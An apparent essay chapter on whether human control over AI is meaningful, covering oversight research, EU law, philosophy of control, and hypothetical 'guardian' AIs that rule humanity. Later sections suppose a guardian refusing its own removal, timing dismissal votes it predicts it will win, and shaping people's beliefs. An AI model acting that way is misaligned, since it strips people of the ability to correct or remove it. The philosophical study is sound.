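Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because people in most of the experiments had no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17 in studies without this feedback, and better by 0.12 in studies with it. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Together they did worse by 0.31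 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it.

The idea is plausible, since an explanation can help people judge an AI only if they find out whether it was right. But the evidence is weak. The estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, and no study assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the ten studies may differ from the rest in other ways.

This fits the field records, where people got little feedback on their overrides. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and a bail judge can never learn what a defendant she detained would have done if released. Neither had a running score like the one the Wolfsburg students saw. Feedback might improve people's overrides, or it might lead them to make fewer. Either result would suit a firm, but someone who wants a say in the decision would regard the two very differently.

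In the 2026 review, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work than when they did not divide it. The comparison was exploratory, but it is consistent with how Claude Code users argue over the plan and leave the steps to the agent. Keeping control may do the least harm to results when people decide things the machine is not better at deciding, such as what they want done.

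### Laws that demand a real say

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

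Because the rule says "solely", a company could easily try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the machine produces. The European Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score of how likely an applicant was to repay, and a bank refused the applicant a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

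This approach correctly looks for nominal control in how people use their formal right to intervene. But a court that looks only at how closely people follow a machine could mistake well-founded agreement for rubber-stamping. It would readily accept that the bail judges made their own decisions, since they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, even though most of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

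Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

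Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight and thinks they fail in two ways. People cannot do what the policies expect of them, as much of the evidence above suggests. The policies also make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case.

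Green's first point is strong as a claim about averages, but the child-welfare workers and the best tenth of the judges are exceptions, and a law could try to reproduce the conditions they worked under. His second point is harder to test, and nobody has shown how many tools a government would have abandoned if it could not promise oversight. When Anthropic found that people were poor at checking commands, it gave most of the checking to another machine, which suggests that testing oversight need not lead an organisation to withdraw a tool.

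Some legal scholars reply that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and slowing a process down. An official who cannot improve a benefits algorithm's decisions may still be the only one who can listen to a claimant. This is a fair reply to Green as long as the law states the official's actual purpose. His objection still holds if a government presents her as a safeguard against errors that she cannot catch.

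### Who takes the blame

A person with nominal control may also be blamed for the machine's failures. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the blame fell on the operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of it fell on the pilots.

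A later case fits her description closely. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had real control, since she could have braked, and she neglected a job she had agreed to do. But the job was to watch a machine that seldom needed intervention, and people's attention tends to fail at that kind of task.

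The wish to avoid blame can also lead people to follow an algorithm. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation shielded judges from blame, because they could point to the algorithm if a defendant they released went on to offend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon after, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

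Whether a person can deflect blame onto a machine or takes the blame for its errors seems to depend on her job. A judge's job is to decide, and following expert advice is a respectable way to do it. A safety driver's only job is to catch the machine's failures, so when it fails, she has failed too. In both cases, fear of blame affects how people use their control, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

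Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting duties on a system's makers and the organisations that use it, as the AI Act does, rather than on the individual overseer. The SCHUFA judgment likewise put responsibility on the agency that produced the score. An open guardian might have no maker left to hold responsible. If it asked people to approve its decisions, someone who approved a disastrous one might blame herself, or others might blame her, for a choice she was never able to judge.

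## Arguments about when control is hollow

Most of the people who tested Claude Code approved a dangerous command that they could have refused. Their veto worked, and they neglected it. A guardian might instead grant rights that could change nothing important, however carefully people used them. The argument that it would do so runs as follows:

1. Control is worth having only if some outcome that its holder cares about depends on how she uses it.
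2. A guardian would permit only choices that leave those outcomes as it wants them.
3. So the control it grants is worthless.

The relevant thought experiments come from work on free will and political liberty. Applying them to a guardian is an inference.

### Choosing what would have happened anyway

Locke (1689), in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagines a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see. The man is glad of the company and would rather stay, so Locke considers his stay voluntary even though he couldn't leave. Locke contrasts him with a man whose arm jerks in a convulsion and hits a friend. Neither man could have done otherwise, but only the man in the room is doing what he wants.

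This suggests that a choice can matter even when its result is certain. But the man may value the company rather than the fact that he chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives another objection, which is that staying in the room and deciding to stay are different acts. He could not avoid staying, but something still depended on him, because he could have decided against it, protested and tried the door.

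*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes a case in which even the decision is unavoidable. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself, so he watches while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide on anything else, Black would step in with a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and Jones would then decide as Black wished. Black can tell in time because, for example, Jones's face always twitches before he makes one of the two choices. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

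Although Jones could not have done otherwise, Frankfurt thinks he deserves the same praise or blame as if Black had never existed, because Black's presence played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt therefore rejects the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. He proposes instead that someone is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. In a footnote, he adds that a machine could take Black's place.

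John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used such cases to separate two kinds of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone has guidance control when she acts from her own reasons, using a way of deliberating that would respond to different reasons. She has regulative control, which is close to effective control, when she can bring about something else. Their example is a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. Sally steers to the right, and the instructor lets her. If she had started to steer anywhere else, he would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she cannot make it go anywhere else.

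A guardian that stood by in the same way would leave people's guidance control intact as long as it did not have to act. If guidance control is worth having, the premise that control needs an effect on outcomes is false. Frankfurt's own claim is only about praise and blame, so extending it to the value of control is a further step, but a plausible one. A woman who marries the man she loves would not think her choice worthless on learning that her parents would have forced the match anyway, though she might still be furious with them.

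### Objections to Frankfurt's case

Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's case works. The main objection is a dilemma about the twitch that Black uses to predict Jones's decision. If the twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, something settled his decision before he made it, and anyone who thinks such prior causes remove responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the twitch doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw it, so he had an alternative.

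Derk Pereboom answered with the case of Joe, who is thinking about cheating on his taxes. Joe would refuse to cheat only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might cheat. A device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. One could have at any moment, but none does, and Joe cheats without the device acting. Since the sign that would trigger the device never appears, it is hard to say that a sign settled his choice. Other defenders imagine a brain in which every path to a different decision is blocked from the start, but that looks very much like a brain in which prior causes have settled the decision.

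Another objection is that Jones has a small alternative. He cannot avoid the action, but he can avoid doing it *on his own*, because he can make Black step in. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible, since Jones would be Black's puppet if Black stepped in. They might matter more under an open guardian. A citizen who forced it to overrule her would not change the result, but other people could see that she had refused. If she cares about making her refusal known, then something that matters to her depends on what she does.

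Some philosophers point out that Jones keeps his general ability to choose differently, much as a driver stranded in the wilderness still knows how to drive. This may preserve the link between responsibility and ability, but knowing how to drive doesn't get the driver home. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* accepts that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but holds that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt has fallen for a bad argument.

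An open guardian differs further from Black because people would know that it was ready to stop them, whereas Jones knows nothing of Black. In another of Frankfurt's cases, Jones hears a threat that would make any reasonable person give in, but he acts on a decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is fully responsible too, though he admits that it would be very hard for anyone to know whether the threat or the earlier decision moved Jones. Similarly, someone who has lived for years under an open guardian and never wants what it forbids may wonder whether she stopped wanting it because she couldn't have it.

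Fischer argues in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control. If he is right, a choice can be fully a person's own and still give her no power. Guidance control therefore has some worth, but it does not protect a person from being overruled. Once Sally wants to turn left, the instructor takes the wheel and she loses guidance control too. A guardian that stood ready to intervene in the same way would leave guidance control only to the people who agreed with it.

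### Freedom by permission

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to distrust what a guardian grants, even when it makes a large difference. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choice more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The dominating agent need not use the power. In the Roman tradition that Pettit draws on, a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed.

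Pettit's modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit thinks she has latitude without liberty, because she can speak only while her boss is willing. A kindly master's servant is in the same position, since every option the servant has depends on the master continuing to allow it.

The employee's right is not hollow, since her speech may change votes and she may care very much about that. Pettit objects that someone else can take the right away at will. In the model with a limit *k* on adjustments, a person could have a large *k* and still be dominated if the machine could set it to zero tomorrow. Pettit therefore supports the suspicion of a guardian without assuming that what it grants would change nothing important.

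One objection is that a master who is certain never to interfere does no harm. If designers built a guardian that could never want to take away a right, people might reasonably care only about the probability of losing that right, which would be close to zero. Pettit's discussion of governments suggests his answer. He distinguishes limits that citizens force on officials from standards that officials choose to meet, and argues that only enforced limits reduce domination. On this view, a guardian's good character would not reduce domination, because it would be a standard the guardian met by itself. The disagreement is about whether dependence is bad in itself or only because masters are so often unkind.

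Pettit thinks people have enough protection, even if it is incomplete, when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social pressure can provide some of that protection, because a rich neighbour may hold back to avoid being shunned. A guardian would probably not mind being shunned, so people would need some other check on it.

Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person. He holds that only natural persons can stand in that relation. This seems to imply that a machine could not subordinate anyone, though the people who controlled it could. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, but less so. Someone who shares his view could therefore mind a guardian less than a king with the same powers.

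### A vote that never decides anything

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks whether a vote would make someone free. The story has nine stages and begins with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master, who becomes kinder, then fairer, and then lets his slaves work wherever they like if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. At the sixth stage, the master hands his powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on how much of everyone's earnings to take and which activities to forbid. The slave later gains the right to argue with them. They then promise to open his ballot if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened. At the last stage they count his vote with theirs, so it still matters only in a tie.

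Nozick ends by asking which of these steps made it no longer the tale of a slave. According to Essential Scholars' (2023) guide to his work, the point of this story and a companion one is that having a say doesn't help an individual when only the majority's decision counts.

The odds of a tie are easy to work out. If *N* other people vote as if tossing fair coins, one more vote decides the result with a probability of about

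√(2/(π*N*))

If each of them instead votes yes with probability ½ + *d*, this figure is multiplied by about *e* to the power −2*Nd*².

| Other voters | Chance that each votes yes | Chance that one more vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 125 |
| 10,000 | 51% | 1 in 930 |
| 10,000 | 55% | About 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 8 billion | 50% | 1 in 112,000 |
| 8 billion | 50.01% | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁴ |

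If everyone in the world voted daily on a guardian's policy and opinion were evenly divided, one person's vote would decide the result only about once in 300 years. If opinion leaned even slightly to one side, that vote would essentially never decide it.

The figures for an electorate that leans one way are too pessimistic because they assume that the lean is known exactly. If the chance of a yes vote is instead equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent, one vote among 8 billion has about a 1 in 800 million chance of deciding the outcome. That chance is too small to protect the voter, but the vote could still be worth casting for other people's sake. If the better policy is worth $100 to every person on Earth, a vote for it has an expected value of $1,000 to humanity as a whole and almost nothing to the voter.

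Voters can also have real control together even though each has almost none. With a 50.01 percent lean, the winning side leads by about 1.6 million votes, and the lead would disappear if 800,000 people, or one voter in 10,000, changed sides. The result depends entirely on what the voters do, and it would be odd to call their control hollow because no single voter holds much of it. The right to argue, which Nozick's slave gets before he has a vote, may therefore be worth more than the vote.

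This reply is less comforting to a permanent minority, whose members can lose every vote in their lives. Kolodny defines equal influence as an equal chance of casting the decisive vote, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely, which he concedes is unrealistic. Under this definition, members of a minority that always loses can still have equal influence.

Pettit thinks a vote must come with other protections. A state should not be able to stop people from leaving, treat like cases differently, or impose whatever laws it wants regardless of its citizens. He suggests a test of whether citizens share control equally enough. If the state decides to build a prison next to someone's house, she should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, meaning that a properly working system would have made the same decision even if officials bore her no ill will. Nozick's slave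 has no such assurance. The other voters can forbid him almost anything, and nothing in the story lets him leave. The tale is therefore a better argument against voting without other protections than against voting itself.

Thomas Simpson objects that a people strong enough to control the state could itself dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that voters are not a single agent that can form new plans against somebody, and that they can act only through constitutional procedures, such as electing representatives or challenging a law. But a majority can use those procedures to elect people who will harm a minority, so the reply depends on courts and other limits that the majority can't easily remove. Pettit offers his account as a sketch of what is possible and doesn't claim that it is feasible.

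All of this assumes that the vote is binding. Nozick remarks that if the master cannot take back the power he transfers, the slave has a new master. If a guardian could annul any result it disliked, its subjects would still have the same master.

### Means, ends and whether the guardian stays

The claim that a guardian would permit only choices that leave outcomes "as it wants them" is ambiguous. The guardian may want a particular result whatever people choose. But it may also be indifferent between several results, or want people to have whichever they choose. In those cases, outcomes would always be as the guardian wanted but would still depend on people's choices. The conclusion that the control it grants is worthless follows only if it wants one fixed result for everything people care about.

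Nozick mentions in passing a master who lets his slave decide any issue about which the master is absolutely indifferent. This control may matter a great deal to the slave, even if it seems empty, because he may care deeply about things the master doesn't. Suppose a guardian insists that a town has safe water but doesn't mind whether its spare land becomes a park or housing. The townspeople may care far more about the land than about who runs the waterworks.

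How plausible the claim is depends on what people would control. They might control means (the ways of reaching a goal), ends (the goals themselves), or whether the arrangement continues.

Control over means is hollow for someone who cares only about the result. If surgery and a drug would work equally well, the choice between them doesn't matter to a patient who only wants to be cured, but it matters a great deal to one who is terrified of surgery. Control over ends is harder to dismiss, because people usually care about their goals. A guardian would presumably rule out some ends, such as starting a war, but it could leave many others open without giving up anything it was trying to protect.

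The charge that control is hollow is strongest for control over whether the guardian stays. A guardian that expected disaster after its removal would have a reason to refuse to go, and the more it cared about people, the stronger that reason would be. Pettit's argument also makes this kind of control the most important, because someone who can choose her ends only while the guardian allows it is in the same position as the employee with a tolerant boss.

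A guardian could even grant people a right to dismiss it without giving them real control. Frankfurt describes Black as an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do. A guardian that could predict voters as well could hold a vote on its removal only when it knew it would win. Every vote would be free and honestly counted, but none would show what would have happened if people had voted to remove it. The guardian could also win by shaping what people believed, which Pettit would count as interference if it deceived or manipulated them.

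A right of dismissal might be nearly useless simply because people had come to depend on the guardian for food and medicine. Removing the guardian would then do so much harm that only a catastrophe would justify it. People could use the threat of dismissal to prevent the worst outcomes but not to influence everyday decisions.

### Whose reasons the system follows

Campaigners and lawyers demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons because they worried that nobody would be responsible when the weapons killed the wrong people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their definition starts from guidance control, so it doesn't require a person to approve or steer each action.

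Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that it always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

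A guardian might pass the tracking test without giving anyone a button, if its makers wanted it to protect people without humiliating them and it changed its behaviour whenever that aim required it. But the test covers only the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, so a guardian could pass while ignoring the reasons of everyone who lives under it. To help decide whether control is hollow, the test would have to include the reasons of the people the guardian governs.

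An account of when control is hollow would also have to say what happens when reasons conflict. In the driving lesson, the car follows Sally's reasons only as long as they lead where the instructor wants to go. To anyone watching, the car would seem to respond to her until she tried to turn left, against the instructor's wishes.

A guardian might meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, which would become harder to meet over time. While the guardian's designers were alive, people could trace its decisions to them. A century later, the only people left to hold responsible might be officials who had approved decisions they couldn't judge, as a safety driver may take the blame for a machine she could barely supervise.

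Neither condition measures how much a particular person can change. An autonomous ambulance could track its designers' reasons and have a clearly responsible operator while its patient had no say. A button that reassigned everyone's job at random would give the person who pressed it enormous effective control, but the result would not track anyone's reasons, and she could not steer it.

### Four questions to ask about a right

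These arguments suggest four questions about any retained control.

One way to judge whether control is hollow is to ask what varies with people's choices. The answer has to include choices they have never made, because a right that people have only used in ways the guardian wanted may fail the first time they use it against the guardian's wishes. It should also distinguish what one person can change from what many can change together.

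*Does the holder care about what varies?* Only she can settle this, and if she cares about none of it, her control is hollow.

A right that a guardian can cancel at will may be valuable while it lasts, but its holder depends on the guardian's permission.

Control can be hollow when the person who has it doesn't know what her choice does. She can't use that choice to get what she wants, and she may accept an arrangement she would reject if she understood it, especially since controls that do nothing can sometimes comfort people.

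| Right | What varies with the choice | Does the holder care? | Who can withdraw it? | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car with dual controls | Nothing about the route, if the instructor insists on it | Only if she wants to go elsewhere | The instructor | Yes, if she has noticed his controls |
| Speaking with an employer's permission | What other people hear | Usually | The employer | Usually |
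| One vote among 8 billion | Almost nothing alone, everything together | Often | Whoever can annul the vote | Few people know the odds |
| Deciding what a master is indifferent about | Whatever he leaves open | It depends on what that is | The master | Only if he tells her the limits |

The answers don't add up to a single score. One person may value a small right that nobody can take away more than a large one held by permission, and someone else may reasonably prefer the large one. An open guardian could answer the question about knowledge by telling people exactly what it would and wouldn't let them change. But until somebody made a choice it opposed, they would have to take its word for how it would respond.

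## Would limited control make an open guardian tolerable?

Several writers have described a guardian that people know about, and their versions leave people very different things to decide. Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed building one as a temporary measure in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machines far smarter than people start to change the world faster than anyone can follow, and Goertzel wants time to work out how to make it go well.

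Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots, and it would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also block any technology that threatened its work. Goertzel says he hates bosses but thinks the Nanny may be necessary for the same reason that governments are.

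People would influence the Nanny in two ways. Its designers would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and they would make it open to suggestions that it was misreading its goals. Neither would give anyone a right they could exercise. The Nanny itself would estimate what the majority would think, so nobody would need to vote, and a minority would get no protection. The Nanny would have to hand over power within 200 years to a more intelligent AI. Most people who agreed to its rule would die before then, unless it succeeded in abolishing involuntary death.

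Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a "benevolent dictator" scenario that leaves people more choice. They have a great deal of control over how they live, but they can't choose who rules them. Everyone knows that an AI runs the world, and everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, sedate or kill them. They can choose between sectors devoted to learning, art, religion, parties or traditional farming. Some rules apply everywhere, such as the bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector can add its own.

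In Tegmark's scenario, most people approve of this arrangement, but the scenario is invented, so their approval isn't evidence. Some of them wish they had more freedom to shape their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. A real guardian with such powers could not take people's silence as a sign that they found its rule tolerable unless they could complain safely.

Having a say in decisions would not resolve every complaint about such a world. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Someone there might have complete control over her own affairs and still feel useless, because a machine could outperform her at everything she does.

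### From a better forecaster to a better ruler

In the forecasting experiments, almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. If people feel the same way about being governed, a guardian could give them very little control and still be accepted by many who would otherwise reject it.

Even if people responded to a guardian in the same way, many would remain opposed. About a third of the participants who could move the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles still refused to use it, and they could make their own forecasts instead. A third of humanity is more than 2.5 billion people, and under a guardian they might have no such alternative.

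Life under a guardian would also differ from the experiments in at least five ways. Nobody has tested how any of these differences would affect acceptance, so the following judgements are inferences.

Participants could turn the model down, but people born under a guardian would never get to choose, which would probably make them less likely to accept it. A small say is attractive in a service people can refuse, but it may seem insulting as a replacement for the right to refuse. Some people would get used to what they could not change and complain less, though more out of resignation than acceptance.

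People's reactions would probably diverge over time. Participants who had been allowed to adjust the model's forecasts were later more willing to use it without adjustments, so people who did well under a guardian might care less and less about having a say. People it kept refusing would instead see more evidence each year that speaking up achieved nothing, as Folger's participants found when they objected to their unfair pay.

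The stakes were a few cents per forecast, whereas a guardian would control people's whole lives. Higher stakes could make people more willing to accept a machine where results are easy to judge, because a woman with cancer has much more reason to want the right diagnosis than a participant has to want a bonus. In choosing a partner or a home, people may care more about having the final say, as they did in the British dating experiment. A guardian could take over all of these decisions at once, which probably makes people less likely to accept it overall.

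A guardian that was far more accurate than people would probably be easier to accept, since it would make fewer errors to resent and people would lose more by refusing its help. But limited control over it would be less useful, because its rare errors would be hard to pick out. If it erred once in 10,000 decisions, someone who noticed 90 percent of its mistakes and wrongly objected to only 1 percent of its good decisions would be right in fewer than 1 percent of her objections. Many participants seem to have wanted the chance to step in when something looked wrong, but with such a guardian that chance would be worth very little.

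Finally, participants adjusted forecasts that affected only their own pay, whereas many of a guardian's decisions, such as where to build a hospital, would affect many people at once. If millions of people shared a small amount of control over these decisions, each would have almost none, which would probably make them less likely to accept the guardian. The effect may be weak, because people already live under governments that they can hardly influence individually.

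Apart from the guardian's accuracy, most of these differences count against it. Giving people a small say would probably make its rule more tolerable than giving them none, but the experiments are weak evidence that a small say would be enough.

### Rule that nobody can follow

People might accept a guardian that still had no right to rule them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Relying on algorithms tends to reduce both participation and understanding, so he argues that it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results. He adapts the argument from the political philosopher David Estlund, who thinks that even if some people know best, others can reasonably object to their rule if they cannot follow the reasons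 behind it.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room, so very different products sit side by side and workers can't find anything without the software. They know that the system saves space, but they can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks people need more than this general knowledge when a system has the power to coerce them. In his view, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though they don't need to know every detail.

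Danaher is sceptical of the obvious remedies. Officials can't review reasoning that no human understands, and if a few experts can understand it, everyone else has to defer to them. Giving each citizen a private AI to explain the system would make people depend on whoever built that AI, and might also make them more passive. He cites teams of humans and computers playing chess, in which a top player could be a handicap because she second-guessed the machine too readily.

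Danaher sets aside AI that seizes power and writes about systems such as software that selects people for tax audits. Extending his argument to a guardian is therefore an inference, but the gap in understanding would be much larger than with such software. A right to change the guardian's decisions slightly would give people a token part in them but no understanding of them. A guardian might explain itself far better than current software, but people would struggle to check whether its explanation gave the real reason for its decision.

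Someone who cares only about results could reply that patients accept anaesthetics they don't understand, but patients can refuse an anaesthetic and may be unable to refuse a guardian. Danaher also points out that if only results mattered, a court could use cruel methods of gathering evidence as long as they made its verdicts more accurate. He still thinks results matter, and he rejects simply dismantling these systems because they can be more accurate than officials and perhaps less biased. In the abstract of a later chapter, which (Roughly) Daily (2020) reprints, he says that algorithmic government can be "both emancipatory and enslaving". Whether a guardian would free people or enslave them depends partly on what it let them decide.

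### Four designs for medical care

Suppose a guardian allocates a scarce treatment. Every year 10,000 patients need it, and there is enough for 4,000. The guardian scores each patient from 0 to 100 by how much the treatment would help them. The scores are evenly spread, so it treats everyone above 60. Those patients average 80 points, for a total benefit of 320,000 points. These numbers are invented to illustrate how four kinds of retained control would differ.

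Each patient may change her own score by up to 2 points. If everyone adds 2 points, the ranking stays the same and the same patients get treated. If only the 200 patients who score between 58 and 60 add 2 points, 100 of them take places from 100 patients who would have benefited slightly more, and the total benefit falls by about 0.03 percent.

Giving patients this right has little downside because it does so little for them. A patient acting alone can gain a place only if her score is between 58 and 60, and a patient with a score of 30 cannot gain one. The forecasters did not have this problem, because their adjustments did not compete with anyone else's. Patients might like the right at first and lose interest when they saw how rarely it worked.

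Under a limited veto, each person can overturn three decisions about her own care in her lifetime. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 patients the guardian turns down use a veto, and these 600 have an average score of 30. They displace 600 patients with an average score of 63, so total benefit falls by about 6 percent.

A veto would let a patient make a large correction when she has important information that the machine lacks. People would also have a reason to think before using a veto, and nobody would ask them to approve every decision, so vetoes might avoid the routine approval seen among users of software agents. But patients displaced by someone else's veto could use their own, and there are only 4,000 treatments for 10,000 people, so the guardian would have to limit how many vetoes could succeed each year. A veto that only let people refuse treatment would not displace anyone, but it would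 not help a patient who had been turned down.

People could have full control within a reserved area while the guardian decides everything else. Each patient could choose the goal of her care, such as living as long as possible or spending more time at home. The region could also distribute 400 of the 4,000 treatments by its own criteria, perhaps favouring parents of young children. Even if the region did no better than picking at random from the patients the guardian had left untreated, the total benefit would fall by only about 4 percent.

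That figure counts only medical benefit. If people in the region think a parent's survival matters more because children depend on her, the guardian's total leaves out something they want. They would then be giving up some medical benefit for a different goal, which isn't the same as making a mistake.

Tegmark's sectors are a large-scale version of this design, and they show that control held by a community can be hollow or even oppressive for some of its members. He describes a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. Two women who fall in love there must go to jail or leave forever and lose their friends.

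Under a revocable mandate, the region votes every ten years on whether to return the allocation to human doctors. If the doctors would achieve 70 percent of the guardian's total benefit and there is a 5 percent chance that voters choose them, the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 percent, or 1.5 percent of that benefit.

The vote would mean little if no doctors could take over from the guardian. Letting doctors allocate care for 5 percent of patients would keep them in practice, at a loss of another 1.5 percent. It would also produce a human record to compare with the guardian's, so voters could see what they would lose by replacing it. But the next vote might come too late for a patient the guardian had just turned down.

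A revocable mandate would help most if the designers had given the guardian the wrong goals. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making Goertzel's Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks a safe Nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. If he is wrong, people would need a way to remove the Nanny, and small adjustments would give them almost no protection.

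The acceptance column in this table is inference, and the costs apply only to the invented example.

| Design | Likely acceptance | Loss of medical benefit | When it becomes hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments of up to 2 points | Fair at first, then lower | About 0.03% | For almost everyone far from the cutoff |
| Three vetoes in a lifetime | High while vetoes work | About 6% if a tenth of those refused use one | If too many people use them at once |
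| A reserved area | High where people disagree about goals | About 4% with random choices | If it leaves out what people care about |
| A revocable mandate | High among those who distrust the guardian | About 3%, including the doctors' practice | If nobody can take over, or the guardian controls the vote |

A reserved area and a revocable mandate would work better together than separately. The reserved area would give people something to decide every day, and the threat of dismissal would discourage the guardian from shrinking it.

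### Harmful or hollow

If these designs give people enough say to matter, people can use it to do harm, but a say narrow enough to be safe may give them little real influence. The small adjustments do almost no harm because they barely change the decisions, and the vetoes help some patients only by taking treatment from others who would benefit more.

One reply is that people may care more about control over ends than over forecasts. A patient may gladly let a machine decide which drug will work and still want to decide whether another year of life is worth the side effects. The guardian could leave that decision to her without making its medicine any worse. It might predict her choice better than she could, but she could still value the authority to make it.

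This reply works well for goals that mainly concern the person who has them, but less well when people's goals conflict. Tegmark's dictator limits how many children people may have and forbids scientists to build a rival superintelligence, and some of its subjects resent both rules. Letting them decide would put everyone else at risk, so the dilemma remains.

People can also care a great deal about choices with small stakes. The Independent illustrates Bostrom's idea of "artificial purpose" with climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do but people still find meaningful. Someone's control over her garden is meaningful if she thinks about the garden every day, even if the guardian doesn't care about it.

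Tegmark is less hopeful. In his scenario, people can still go rock climbing or rediscover scientific laws, but they know these are only entertainment, and many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. This seems too pessimistic as a general prediction, since climbers already know that nobody needs them to reach the top. But control over something small, such as a garden, would not satisfy someone who objects to having a ruler she did not choose.

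Trust could also reduce the harm from giving people control, because a right does harm only when people use it badly. People who trusted the guardian might keep wide powers but seldom use them. In the medical example, if one refused patient in 100 used a veto instead of one in ten, the loss would fall from about 6 percent to 0.6 percent. Some of the forecasters gave up their adjustments after using them, and experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approval more often while still interrupting it when they chose. A guardian could therefore start by granting generous rights and let people decide which ones to stop using.

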